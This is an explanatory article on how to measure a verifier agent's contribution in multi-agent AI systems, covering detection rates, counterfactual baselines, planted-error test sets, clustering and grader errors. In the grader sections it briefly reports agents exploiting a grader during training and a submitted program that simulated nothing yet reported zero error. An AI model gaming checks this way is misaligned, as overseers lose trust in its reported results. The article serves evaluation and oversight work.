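# How to measure what a verifier agent contributes to a multi-agent AI system

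## What a verifier agent does and what its contribution could mean

An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop. It receives a goal, calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the results, and continues until it judges the task finished. A multi-agent system divides a task among several such agents. A common division pairs a generator, which produces the work (an answer to a question, a change to some code, a payment ready to send), with a verifier, which judges that work and can accept, reject, criticise or block it. Larger teams have more roles. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides software tasks among a planner, an executor and a verifier.

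A verifier adds time and expense to every task, including tasks the generator would have got right anyway. Whether it is worth using depends on what it is allowed to do and what counts as its contribution, so the answer can differ greatly even for the same system.

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) find the word "verification" used loosely for self-critique, confidence estimation, the reranking of candidate answers and formal proof. They reserve it for a check that meets four conditions: a component other than the generator issues the verdict, the verdict is binding, each verifier inspects work at only one level of the specification (such as a single step or the final answer), and the system declines to answer after a set number of rejections. They also distinguish gates, which are ordinary program logic such as a test suite, from judges, which are model calls.

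In many systems the verifier's verdict is not binding, which matters a lot for measurement. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares two arrangements of the same model on 4,181 hard mathematics problems. In one, a planner, an executor and a reviewer have separate roles, and the team can ignore the reviewer's criticism. In the other, all the agents see the criticism in a shared discussion and approve the answer together. The separate reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error 86% of the time, against 64% in the discussion. But its team scored lower, and correct criticism was much less likely to change the team's answer.

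### What the verifier is allowed to do

A gating verifier allows or blocks an action proposed by the generator. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the verifier checks each tool call that would change something before the agent makes it. It reads the pending call, the applicable policy and the conversation so far, marks each requirement as met or not met, and then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent a message of one to three sentences. The value of such a gate is the harm it prevents by blocking bad actions, minus the value lost by blocking good ones, but a blocked action leaves no result to grade.

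Other verifiers send work back for revision. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) has a verifier that audits another agent's explanation and provisional ruling on a claim, then either approves them or answers "revise" with a list of corrections. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a similar critic for coding agents in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. The critic starts with a fresh context, receives the task and access to the live workspace, and can run its own checks, but it has no permission to change the work, so the coding agent makes the changes. The benefit of a revision request therefore depends on both agents, because even a good critique does not improve the work if the generator cannot act on it.

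A verifier can also pick one of several attempts by the generator, which is called best-of-N selection. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a verifier built for this, which turns each completed run into a certificate listing the checks it carried out and the evidence for its decision. Unlike revision, selection can't produce a result better than the best attempt. The verifier can only improve the result on tasks where the attempts differ in quality, because its choice makes no difference when they are all right or all wrong.

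Undoing a step is rarer. In *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (2025), an assistant reads the whole history after each action. When it finds an error, the system resets the environment and replays the actions that came before the error, and the generator continues from there using the assistant's explanation. This works in a simulator. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, distinguishes reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. It calls rollback the rarest capability. In the vast majority of the systems it covers, an agent that takes an irreversible action based on a bad record has no way to return to a known good state.

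Finally, some verifiers edit the work themselves. *UserSWE* (2026) tests coding agents in conversation with a simulated user. One model drafts the user's next message and verdicts on the agent's work, and a reviewer then keeps the draft, replaces it with a complete rewrite, or stops the run. Editing makes the contribution of checking harder to measure, because a strong model used as a verifier may simply be doing the task again, and the improvement would then measure its skill as a generator.

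### A running example and the basic rates

In a simple system, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and a generator revises once after a rejection. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran this arrangement on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. The following example uses fictional, rounder numbers. The generator answers 1,000 tasks and gets 200 wrong, as judged by a grader outside the system (a test or an answer key). The verifier, which does not see the answer key, rejects 140 of the wrong answers and 40 of the 800 correct ones.

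| Generator's first answer | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Correct | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Revision corrects 70 of the wrong answers (repairs) and makes 10 of the correct ones wrong (damage), leaving 860 correct.

Four rates come straight from the table.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | Share of the generator's answers that are wrong before any checking | 200 of 1,000 |
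| Recall | Share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects | 140 of 200 |
| False-rejection rate | Share of correct answers that the verifier rejects | 40 of 800 |
| Precision | Share of rejections that fall on wrong answers | 140 of 180 |

The verifier accepted 60 of the 200 wrong answers, so its false-acceptance rate is 30%, which is one minus recall. Medicine has other names for these quantities. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* uses "sensitivity" for recall, "specificity" for one minus the false-rejection rate, and "positive predictive value" for precision.

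The denominators deserve attention. Recall and the false-rejection rate each look at one row of the first table, so the mix of right and wrong answers does not enter into them. Precision looks down a column, and the mix does enter. Write *b* for the base error rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-rejection rate. Then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If a better generator is wrong on only 100 of the 1,000 tasks, and the verifier keeps the same recall and false-rejection rate, the verifier rejects 70 wrong answers and 45 correct ones. Its precision drops even though the verifier has not changed. Medical statisticians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test. This assumption is more doubtful for verifiers, since a better generator's remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

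### Four things called "contribution"

In the example, the verifier detected 140 errors and the system corrected 70. The number of correct final answers rose by 60, from 800 to 860. People report each of these counts (140, 70 and 60) as the verifier's contribution, but ranking two verifiers by different counts can give opposite orders.

Tanveer's experiment includes an example of this. The generator solved 52 of the 100 problems unaided, and each reviewer then saw the same first answers. A reviewer running on the same model as the generator rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers. These rejections led to 9 repairs, and the final score was 58. A reviewer from a different model family rejected only 27 of the wrong answers, but 12 repairs followed and the final score was 64. The first reviewer therefore ranks higher on errors detected but lower on repairs and final score. The gap between 58 and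 64 is not statistically significant with 100 problems, and Tanveer does not claim otherwise.

Studies also define "detected" differently. Tanveer counts a rejection of a wrong answer. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) counts a detection whenever an agent's answer differs from the one it received, whatever the reason, and acknowledges that this cannot tell a deliberate revision from random variation. Under this definition, an objection that the generator ignores is not a detection. Tanveer's recall figures and this paper's detection rates are therefore not comparable. Corrections also need to be counted separately from detections, because between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong across the paper's 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method.

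Unlike the other measures, share of credit divides one total among all the agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages what an agent adds to each group of other agents it could join. An agent that lowers the system's performance can receive a negative share. The counts in the running example are not enough to calculate the verifier's share, which also depends on how each agent, and each smaller group of agents, performs without the rest.

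### Compared with what?

All four quantities depend on a comparison between the run that took place and one that did not. This is obvious for the change in the final result, but it also holds for a repair, since the generator might have fixed its answer on a second look without any critique. Even a detection matters mainly because the error would otherwise have gone through.

This problem arose earlier in research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn from one shared reward. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) discusses difference rewards, which value an agent's action as the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action instead. The paper points out that the default can be hard to choose. For a verifier, the natural candidate is accepting everything. Other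 candidates are rejecting outputs at random at the verifier's own rejection rate, or simply asking the generator to check its own work.

The choice can change the answer a great deal. Zhang and colleagues measured both an independent critic and a gate with no critic behind it, which refuses the generator's first attempt to finish and tells it to keep working. Averaged over seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, their best critic design solved 6.6 percentage points more tasks than the system with no added verification. Their best gate gained 6.2. So the critic is worth 6.6 points compared with nothing and 0.4 points compared with telling the generator to try harder. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the corresponding figures are 9.5 and 3.5. (Picking the best of several designs after seeing the scores flatters both sides, so the small differences deserve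 little weight.)

Removing an agent measures something different from changing what it wrote. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Trace Is the State* that when other agents read an agent's messages, deleting that agent changes what all the others receive, so the comparison measures the effect of the agent's presence. To measure the effect of one message, the researchers replace it with other messages the same agent could have sent at that point and run the rest of the system to the end.

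The value of a single rejection depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a verifier rejects a wrong answer, and would reject it nine times in ten if asked repeatedly. Suppose also that a rejection always leads to a repair, while an acceptance leaves the answer wrong. Compared with accepting, the rejection is worth one correct answer, which is relevant to deciding whether to have the verifier. It is worth only 1 − 0.9, or a tenth of a correct answer, compared with the verifier's own average behaviour. Someone training the verifier wants this second number because it shows whether the verdict was better than the verifier's usual standard.

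*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) assigns credit from a single finished run, without rerunning any agent. It traces each scored element of the output back through the messages it drew on and works out which sets of agents suffice to support it. A claim that a smaller set of agents suffices is a claim about a team that never ran, so the method still relies on a comparison, whose result it infers from the text. I expect verifiers to receive little credit from this method, because a bare "accept" adds almost no content to the answer. The paper also reports agents whose small semantic contribution went with a large loss when they failed.

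A working system's log records only the run that happened, and its list of the verifier's catches covers even less. In the running example, that list would contain 180 rejections, 40 of them mistaken, but none of the 60 wrong answers that passed. When the verifier blocks an action, the log doesn't show whether the action would have done harm. It also doesn't show errors that the generator never made because it expected a check. This difficulty is familiar in company management, the setting of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), a paper on process improvement.

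## Preparing test cases with known errors

The rates in the running example depend on knowing which of the 1,000 answers were wrong. To get test cases with known errors, evaluators collect errors the generator made, plant errors in existing work, or make controlled changes to work they know is correct.

### Where the errors come from

Natural errors are the generator's own mistakes, as labelled by a grader. They have the difficulty and mix of types that the verifier will face in use, so they are the best basis for an overall recall figure. They can be slow to collect when the generator rarely errs. If it errs on 2% of tasks, 1,000 graded answers will contain only about 20 errors, and perhaps none of the rare kind that matters most. The sample also leaves out any errors the grader missed.

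An evaluator who plants errors knows where each one is, even in a document too long for anyone to list every natural error, and can insert as many of a rare type as the test needs. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024), contractors inserted bugs into model-written code for a critic model to find. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

Detection rates can be much higher for planted errors than for errors a model makes by itself. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers with a low confidence score. They planted failures in correct answers, using the kinds that the system's checks were meant to catch. The checks that use a judge model withheld 70–90% of these altered answers, while the score withheld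 only 43.7% of the answers the model got wrong by itself. Even the 70–90% overstates detection, because the system also withheld many of the unaltered control answers. The designers had anticipated the planted failures, but the real failure that most concerns Venkat and Anjali is a valid query over real tables that answers a different question from the one the user asked.

Evaluators can make two kinds of test case by altering the same correct work. Some changes introduce an error, and others, such as rewording a sentence or swapping two independent steps, should make no difference. A good verifier rejects the first kind and accepts the second. Testing both kinds shows whether the verifier detects errors or just tends to reject work, and which changes it responds to. But this method only covers changes that somebody thought to make, and the altered versions may not look like anything a generator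 would produce.

It therefore makes sense to measure the overall rates on natural errors where a grader exists, and to use planted errors and alterations to find which types of error the verifier misses.

### Choosing and inserting the errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, offer a good model for planting errors. They altered 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, using four types of error (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues) at three levels of severity. For citations, the subtle version slightly misquotes a value, the clear version attributes a method to the wrong source, and the blatant version reverses the conclusion of the cited paper. Each paper had three altered copies with four errors each, so that every combination of type and severity appeared once across the copies. Putting all twelve errors in one copy would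 have made it much less like a typical paper.

"Severity" here means how easy an error is to notice. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) graded planted errors as critical, major or minor, which is closer to how much they matter. A subtle error can do the most harm, so recording both ratings is useful.

The overall detection rate depends largely on the mix of error types. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with a long structured prompt detected 79.5% of the numerical errors, 75.6% of the mathematical ones and 72.7% of the general ones, but only 18.2% of the citation errors. Its overall rate was 61.3% because the four types were about equally common. If 70% of real errors concerned citations and the other three types made up 10% each, the same reviewer would detect about 36%.

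Ideally the evaluator would weight each type by how often it occurs in real work, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) suggests for its own set of 100 planted errors. The difficulty is that someone must find the real errors before counting them. The paper considers using the best available reviewers to find them and then correcting for how often those reviewers miss each type. This fails for any type that no reviewer can catch. (Estimating the total number of missed errors from planted ones runs into a similar problem.)

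An inserted change also has to be an error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a model writes a replacement passage and explains why it is wrong, and a checklist then filters the results. The filter removes edits that amount to typos, for instance because nothing later in the paper uses the changed value. It also removes harmless edits, such as changing a parameter to another value within its permitted range.

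A single edit can create further errors by accident. Changing a total in a financial report may contradict three other pages, making the planted error easier to find than the evaluator intended. For the financial documents in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a model first checked whether each error suited its context, and five experts then removed edits that might introduce unintended errors. Human checking is also useful because a model asked to confirm the planted errors may reject those that models cannot recognise, which would make recall look too high.

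Every altered document needs a clean copy, meaning one without planted errors. The clean copy shows how often the verifier objects when nobody has inserted an error. It also helps interpret objections to the altered copy, because an objection that appears in both versions can't be a response to the planted error. A clean copy may still contain other errors, so Zubeldia and colleagues sorted objections to clean copies into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases, using code, computer algebra and panels of models to decide.

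### Matching objections to the planted list

If a verifier only accepts or rejects work, the evaluator can compare its verdict with the known status of the work. If the verifier writes a list of findings, the evaluator also needs a rule for deciding whether a finding refers to a planted error.

Song's test had 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each item contained five planted errors, for a total of 150: a factual error, an internal inconsistency, a failure to allow for the working context, a missing way to recover from failure, and missing functionality. Song's points system compares each finding with the errors in the same item as follows.

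| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Finding names the same line as the error | 3 |
| Otherwise, finding names a line within five lines of it | 1 |
| Share of the error's keywords that appear in the finding | 0 to 4 |
| Finding has the same type label | 1 |

The finding is matched to the planted error with the highest score, provided that score is at least 2. Each planted error counts only once per review, and every unmatched finding counts as a false positive.

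This rule can accept wrong findings and miss correct ones. A finding on the right line gets 3 points, enough to count as a match, even if it describes a different problem. A finding four lines away with the right type label gets 2, which is also enough. A correct finding might get only the single point for its type if it cites a section instead of a line and is written in English, because the keywords come from Korean text. Song did not check the matches by hand.

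A panel of models can compare meanings instead. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each review and the list of planted errors to three models from different companies and took the majority decision. Where the panel was split or unsure, another model call decided with access to the full paper. The first three judges agreed in 93.5% of cases, and the extra call reversed 2.7%. The process is therefore consistent, but models can agree on a wrong match, so it is still worth checking a sample by hand. A quick way to test keyword rules is to apply them to cases they should not match. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, applied the keywords for each of eight code-review cases to the other seven and found false matches in 4 of 56 pairings.

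A finding can also be real but missing from the list. Suppose a reviewer reports ten problems, of which three match planted errors, four are genuine defects that were already there, and three are mistaken. Under Song's rule the reviewer's precision is 30%, but 70% of its findings are correct. It is sensible to have someone judge the unlisted findings and count the genuine ones separately. Adding them to the list would bias recall, because the only defects added would be ones that some reviewer had already found.

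### What the cross-model study found

Song tested whether a different model makes a better reviewer than the model that produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 items and, according to the run logs, also inserted the errors. It then reviewed the items, either in the same conversation or in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the same items. The table covers the conditions in which the review prompt contained only the item. Song calculated F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each review and then averaged the scores.

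| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second pass in that conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

Only the second pass differed significantly in F1 from the same model in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 had much higher recall than the fresh session, but language may explain part of the difference. The keyword rule favours Korean, and in the first of three runs, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while the other reviewers wrote mostly in Korean.

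The clearer result is that one fresh-session review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh-session reviews found 64, a significant difference. But on the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. The benefit may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair also included the best fresh-session run, which found 56 errors, while the other two found 37 and 29.

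### Why 24 defects may not be 24 tests

Suppose an evaluator plants 24 defects, four in each of six files. The verifier finds every defect in four of the files and none in the other two, perhaps because those two are long and it stops reading early. It has therefore found 16 of the 24 defects, or 67%. If the 24 results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 19 percentage points either way. But all four results within each file are the same, so the test contains only six independent results, and the margin doubles to about 38 points.

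Statisticians call this clustering. Usually the results within a file are only partly alike, and a standard approximation covers the cases in between:

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of defects, *m* the number per file, and *ρ* the correlation between results in the same file. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 24 defects are worth 9.6 independent tests. Planting eight defects in each file instead of four raises this only to 10.7, while doubling the number of files raises it to 19.2.

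Kwon found that repeated runs on the same file cause the same problem. The study used eight files with planted defects and ran each version of a code-review system three times per file, giving 24 results per version. A version with two review passes found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 for a version with one pass. Fisher's exact test, which treats all 24 results as independent, gives a p-value of 0.017, which many papers would report as a significant improvement.

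Kwon then compared the versions file by file. The two-pass version did better on five files and equally well on three. If the versions were equally good, each of the five differences would be equally likely to favour either one. That gives 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, and in two of them all five differences favour the same version, as they did here. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625. The p-value for another comparison, between a different two-pass version and an outside tool, rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Neither result is significant after the correction.

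Most of the first difference existed before the second pass began. The two-pass version found the defect in 20 runs on its first pass, although the stored prompts for that pass were identical to those of the one-pass version. The second pass found it in only two more runs. Without the correction, Kwon could have credited the second pass with the whole difference.

More runs on the same eight files would not have fixed this. Kwon estimates that a follow-up needs 12 to 25 files for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Twelve are enough if the better version wins on 60% of files, and 25 if it wins on 30%, assuming it loses on none. Analysts can also account for clustering when they calculate uncertainty. Song averaged the repeated reviews of each item before testing, and Zubeldia and colleagues resampled whole papers instead of individual errors.

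### When the grader is wrong

All of these measurements assume that the grader is right, which isn't always true. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents repair software that no longer runs or write engineering programs from a specification, and hidden test programs grade the results. The researchers found 28 defects in their own graders, of which 24 failed correct work and two passed incorrect work. They had initially blamed the model for all but one of the 28.

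Grader errors distort a verifier's score. In the running example, the verifier accepted 60 answers that the grader marked wrong. If 20 of these were in fact correct, there were only 180 real errors and recall was 78%, not 70%. The evaluator should recheck the 100 answers on which the verifier and the grader disagreed, along with a random sample of the other 900. Rechecking the disagreements alone can only improve the verifier's figures, because it misses cases where both were wrong.

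Liu and colleagues recommend three checks on a grader:

- Solve each task by the method that the specification prescribes, and see whether the result passes. This uncovered four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet.
- Look for failed submissions that agree with each other. Three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which turned out to include a scale factor missing from the specification. Agreement is only a reason to investigate, since in another case four submissions agreed and the reference was right.
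- Recalculate anything that a submission reports about itself. One fluid-dynamics task gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing. It evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported its own error measure as zero.

Controlled alterations can test a grader just as they test a verifier. Kwon made small changes to 12 true claims about code to make them false, then mixed them with 12 unaltered true claims. The grader rejected all 12 false claims, kept 11 of the true ones, and abstained on the last. However, six of the false claims were statements that the code was correct, so the grader could have rejected them by their form without reading the file. Kwon discarded an earlier version of the test, in which labels gave away which claims were false.

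*ARE* (2025), a Meta platform for testing agents in simulated environments such as a smartphone, combines alterations with real runs. Its grader compares the changes an agent makes, such as sending an email, with a correct sequence written by human annotators. The developers altered these correct actions in ways that should either preserve or spoil the result, then checked that the grader responded accordingly. They could repeat this quickly while developing the grader, but it caught only behaviour they had anticipated. During training experiments, agents learned to exploit the grader, so the developers had to add another check.

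They therefore also labelled 450 real agent runs by hand. The grader agreed with the human labels 98% of the time. A simpler grader, which gave the same language model all the actions and criteria at once, agreed only 72% of the time. It was too lenient, and only 53% of the runs it passed deserved to pass, compared with 99% for the full grader. Evaluating a verifier with such a lenient grader would count many of the verifier's missed errors as correct acceptances and some of its justified rejections as mistakes.

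## Measuring how many errors the verifier detects

Once the test cases have reliable labels, the evaluator can calculate the verifier's detection rates. In the running example, recall is 70%, the false-rejection rate is 5% and precision is 78%.

### Precision changes with the generator

Precision falls as the generator improves, and it falls steeply once errors are rare. If only 2% of answers are wrong, then in every 1,000 answers a verifier with the same recall and false-rejection rate rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Only 14 of its 63 rejections are right, so its precision is 22%.

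Higher recall would barely raise precision. Even a verifier that caught all 20 errors would have a precision of only 29%, because the 49 false rejections would remain. To get back to 78% precision with the same recall, the verifier would have to reject 4 correct answers instead of 49, a false-rejection rate of 0.4%.

A precision figure therefore does not apply to a system with a different error rate. The evaluator should measure recall and the false-rejection rate, then calculate precision for the error rate expected in use. This matters most when errors are far more common in the test set than in real work. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared 13 independent tools that check whether a paper's references are real, on a test set where just over half the references were false. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 47.6% of the false references and 5.0% of the real ones, which gives a precision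 of 92%. If only 2% of references were false, its precision would be 16% at the same rates, and none of the other 12 tools would have a higher precision.

A tool with lower precision can be the better choice. If 20 of 1,000 references were false, Gemini 2.5 Pro would find about 10 of them and wrongly reject 49 real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would find 18 but wrongly reject 158 real ones, so its precision would be only 10%. The choice depends on how much a missed false reference matters and how long it takes a person to check a rejected reference.

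### Recall means little without the false-rejection rate

A verifier that rejects everything has a recall of 100%. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) found seven models that rejected every set of company accounts when asked whether the accounts were consistent. The test used the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large American companies. Each model saw 105 sets of statements, 43 of them clean and 62 with one planted error, such as a net income figure that differs between two statements. The prompt listed accounting relationships to check. Panda also ran an ordinary program that checks 15 such relationships.

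| Verifier | Recall | False-rejection rate | F1 | Recall minus false-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Rule-based program | 51.6% | 0% | 68.1% | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 60.8% | 29.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 65.6% | 14.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% | 19.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 71.1% | 3.4 |
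| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 75.2% | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 74.4% | 3.1 |
| Seven other models | 100% | 100% | 74.3% | 0 |

F1 hides the problem because it ranks the seven models that rejected everything above the program, which found half the errors without rejecting any correct answers. The last column, Youden's J, is a better summary. It is zero for any verifier whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, whether it rejects everything, nothing or a random half. In the running example, J is 65 points. When errors are rare, J isn't enough to choose between verifiers, because it gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of false rejections, even though the latter then affects far more answers.

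Many of the false alarms probably came from the prompt. It included, for example, a check that cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, although the statements left out other current assets. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the model flagged a real but harmless discrepancy. Panda wrote a prompt that warns about omitted items but did not compare the models using it. The rates therefore describe each model together with the original prompt. They also don't carry over between model versions, since the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both rejected everything.

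Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The planted changes often left decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions, and when Panda rounded the figures, recall fell to 79%. The false-rejection rate stayed at zero, but the test included only 43 clean statements, so the 95% confidence interval extends to 8.2%. If 2% of real statements contained an error, precision could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. Lowering the upper limit of the false-rejection interval to 0.4% would take about 950 clean statements with no false rejections.

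### Reviewing finished code

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested how well ten recent models could review code that coding agents had submitted as finished. Hidden tests determined which implementations were correct. Each wrong implementation had a correct counterpart, written by the same agent for the same request, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, even though they could write and run their own tests.

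Seven of the reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Recall can be misleading by itself. GPT-6 Astra had a recall of about 60%, but it also rejected 58% of the correct code, so its verdicts carried almost no information. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of the wrong code and 8% of the correct code, which gives a J of 15 points.

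The choice of errors may partly explain why these results are so much poorer than the 85% recall of the same-model reviewer in Tanveer's mathematics experiment. The agents had judged this code correct before submitting it, so they had probably already fixed many of the obvious mistakes. A verifier that checks such an agent will face the same kind of error. Some of the wrong code may also have failed for reasons no reviewer could see, because a model wrote the specifications from the hidden tests and no human has reviewed them.

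The reviewers' verdicts also depended on which model wrote the code. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but 37–52% of those by other models. They also rejected correct code less often when it was their own. An evaluator should therefore test a verifier on work by the generator it will check.

### Scores and thresholds

Some verifiers return a score, such as the probability that an answer is wrong, and the system rejects any answer that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-rejection rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-rejection rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every wrong answer scores higher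 than every correct one.

AUROC does not depend on the base error rate, but it includes thresholds that nobody would use. If only 2% of answers are wrong, a verifier is useful mainly at very low false-rejection rates, and two verifiers with the same AUROC can have very different recall at those rates. Recall at the highest false-rejection rate the system can tolerate is therefore more informative. The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the rates on another, since a threshold tuned to the test cases will look better than it is.

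Changing the threshold doesn't help a verifier detect errors it never checks for. Panda's program checked 15 relationships in each set of statements and rejected the set if any was off by more than a chosen percentage. On the full collection of 1,942 planted errors, tightening the tolerance from 5% to 0.01% raised recall from 21.5% to 52.8%. The remaining errors broke relationships the program did not check. Extending the program to 30 relationships raised recall to 100%, but the false-rejection rate also rose to 100% because some of the new rules did not hold in clean accounts.

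Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a verifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated verifier gives each of 100 answers an 80% chance of being wrong, about 80 of them are wrong. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues treat a calibration error above 0.2 as unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.297 even though it raised few false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised three times as many false alarms but scored 0.041.

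Calibration also depends on the base error rate. Suppose half the answers in a test set are wrong, and 80% of those the verifier rates as 80% likely to be wrong are in fact wrong. If the share of wrong answers drops to 2% and the verifier scores right and wrong answers as before, only about 7.5% of the answers with that rating will be wrong.

### Rates by type and severity

An overall recall figure can hide a type of error that the verifier never finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference. Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL-72B then reviewed the manuscripts. Both models date from around the end of 2024, so the results are more useful as an example of uneven detection than as a guide to how current models would do. An error counted as detected only if the review identified where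 it was and what was wrong. The table gives detection rates when the models received an ordinary review prompt and manuscripts without their figures.

| Planted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 28% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |
| All types | 18% | 11% |

Detection averaged 12.1% across both models, with and without figures. An added instruction to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures raised it to 22.2%. Alharbi reports no false-alarm rate for clean manuscripts, so it is unclear how many mistaken objections came with the improvement.

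Recall also needs to be broken down by severity. Suppose 20 of the 200 wrong answers in the running example are severe, and the verifier rejects only 6 of them but 134 of the other 180. Its overall recall is still 70%, but its recall on severe errors is 30%. With so few severe cases, the 95% interval for recall on them runs from about 15% to 52%, which is a good reason to plant more severe errors.

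The false-rejection rate can vary with the kind of correct work being checked. Kim and colleagues found in *HALLMARK* that most language models were too ready to reject real papers published after the models' training data ended. A test set of only older papers would not reveal this. They also found that the top-ranked verifier changed depending on whether a real paper cited with inaccurate details counted as a false reference. Reporting a separate rate for each type lets readers apply their own definition of a false reference.

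### Missing and unreadable verdicts

Sometimes the verifier gives no usable verdict because the call fails, the model refuses, or the software can't interpret the reply. Suppose 60 of the 820 acceptances in the running example were unreadable replies that the system treated as acceptances, 20 on wrong answers and 40 on correct ones. The rates depend on how the evaluator counts these replies.

| Missing verdicts count as | Recall | False-rejection rate | Precision |
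|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances | 140 of 200 (70%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 78% |
| Rejections | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 67% |
| Neither (left out) | 140 of 180 (78%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 78% |

Counting abstentions as acceptances measures how this system performs in practice, while leaving them out measures the verifier's judgement when it gives a verdict. Both figures are useful, but a comparison should treat every verifier the same way. *HALLMARK*'s main comparison leaves out the language models' "uncertain" verdicts but counts abstentions by the researchers' own rule-based checker as acceptances. This gives the checker a recall of 82%, which rises to 99% if its abstentions are also left out. In *TeamBench*, the verifiers' false-acceptance rate was 49% among the verdicts they gave, but 22% when Kim and colleagues counted 942 missing verdicts as failures.

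How researchers count unreadable verdicts can also change a ranking. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) uses judge models to grade answers to questions about medicines. About half of the verdicts on answers from the system's "graph" mode were unreadable, compared with about a third for its "linear" mode. Graph mode ranked higher when the researchers dropped unreadable verdicts, but linear mode did when they counted them as "no".

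The rule for counting unreadable judgements sometimes makes little difference. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 5.8% of 52,500 judgements were unreadable, and recounting them changed the total error rate by less than two percentage points for five of the seven models. Trying all three rules takes little work and shows whether the choice matters.

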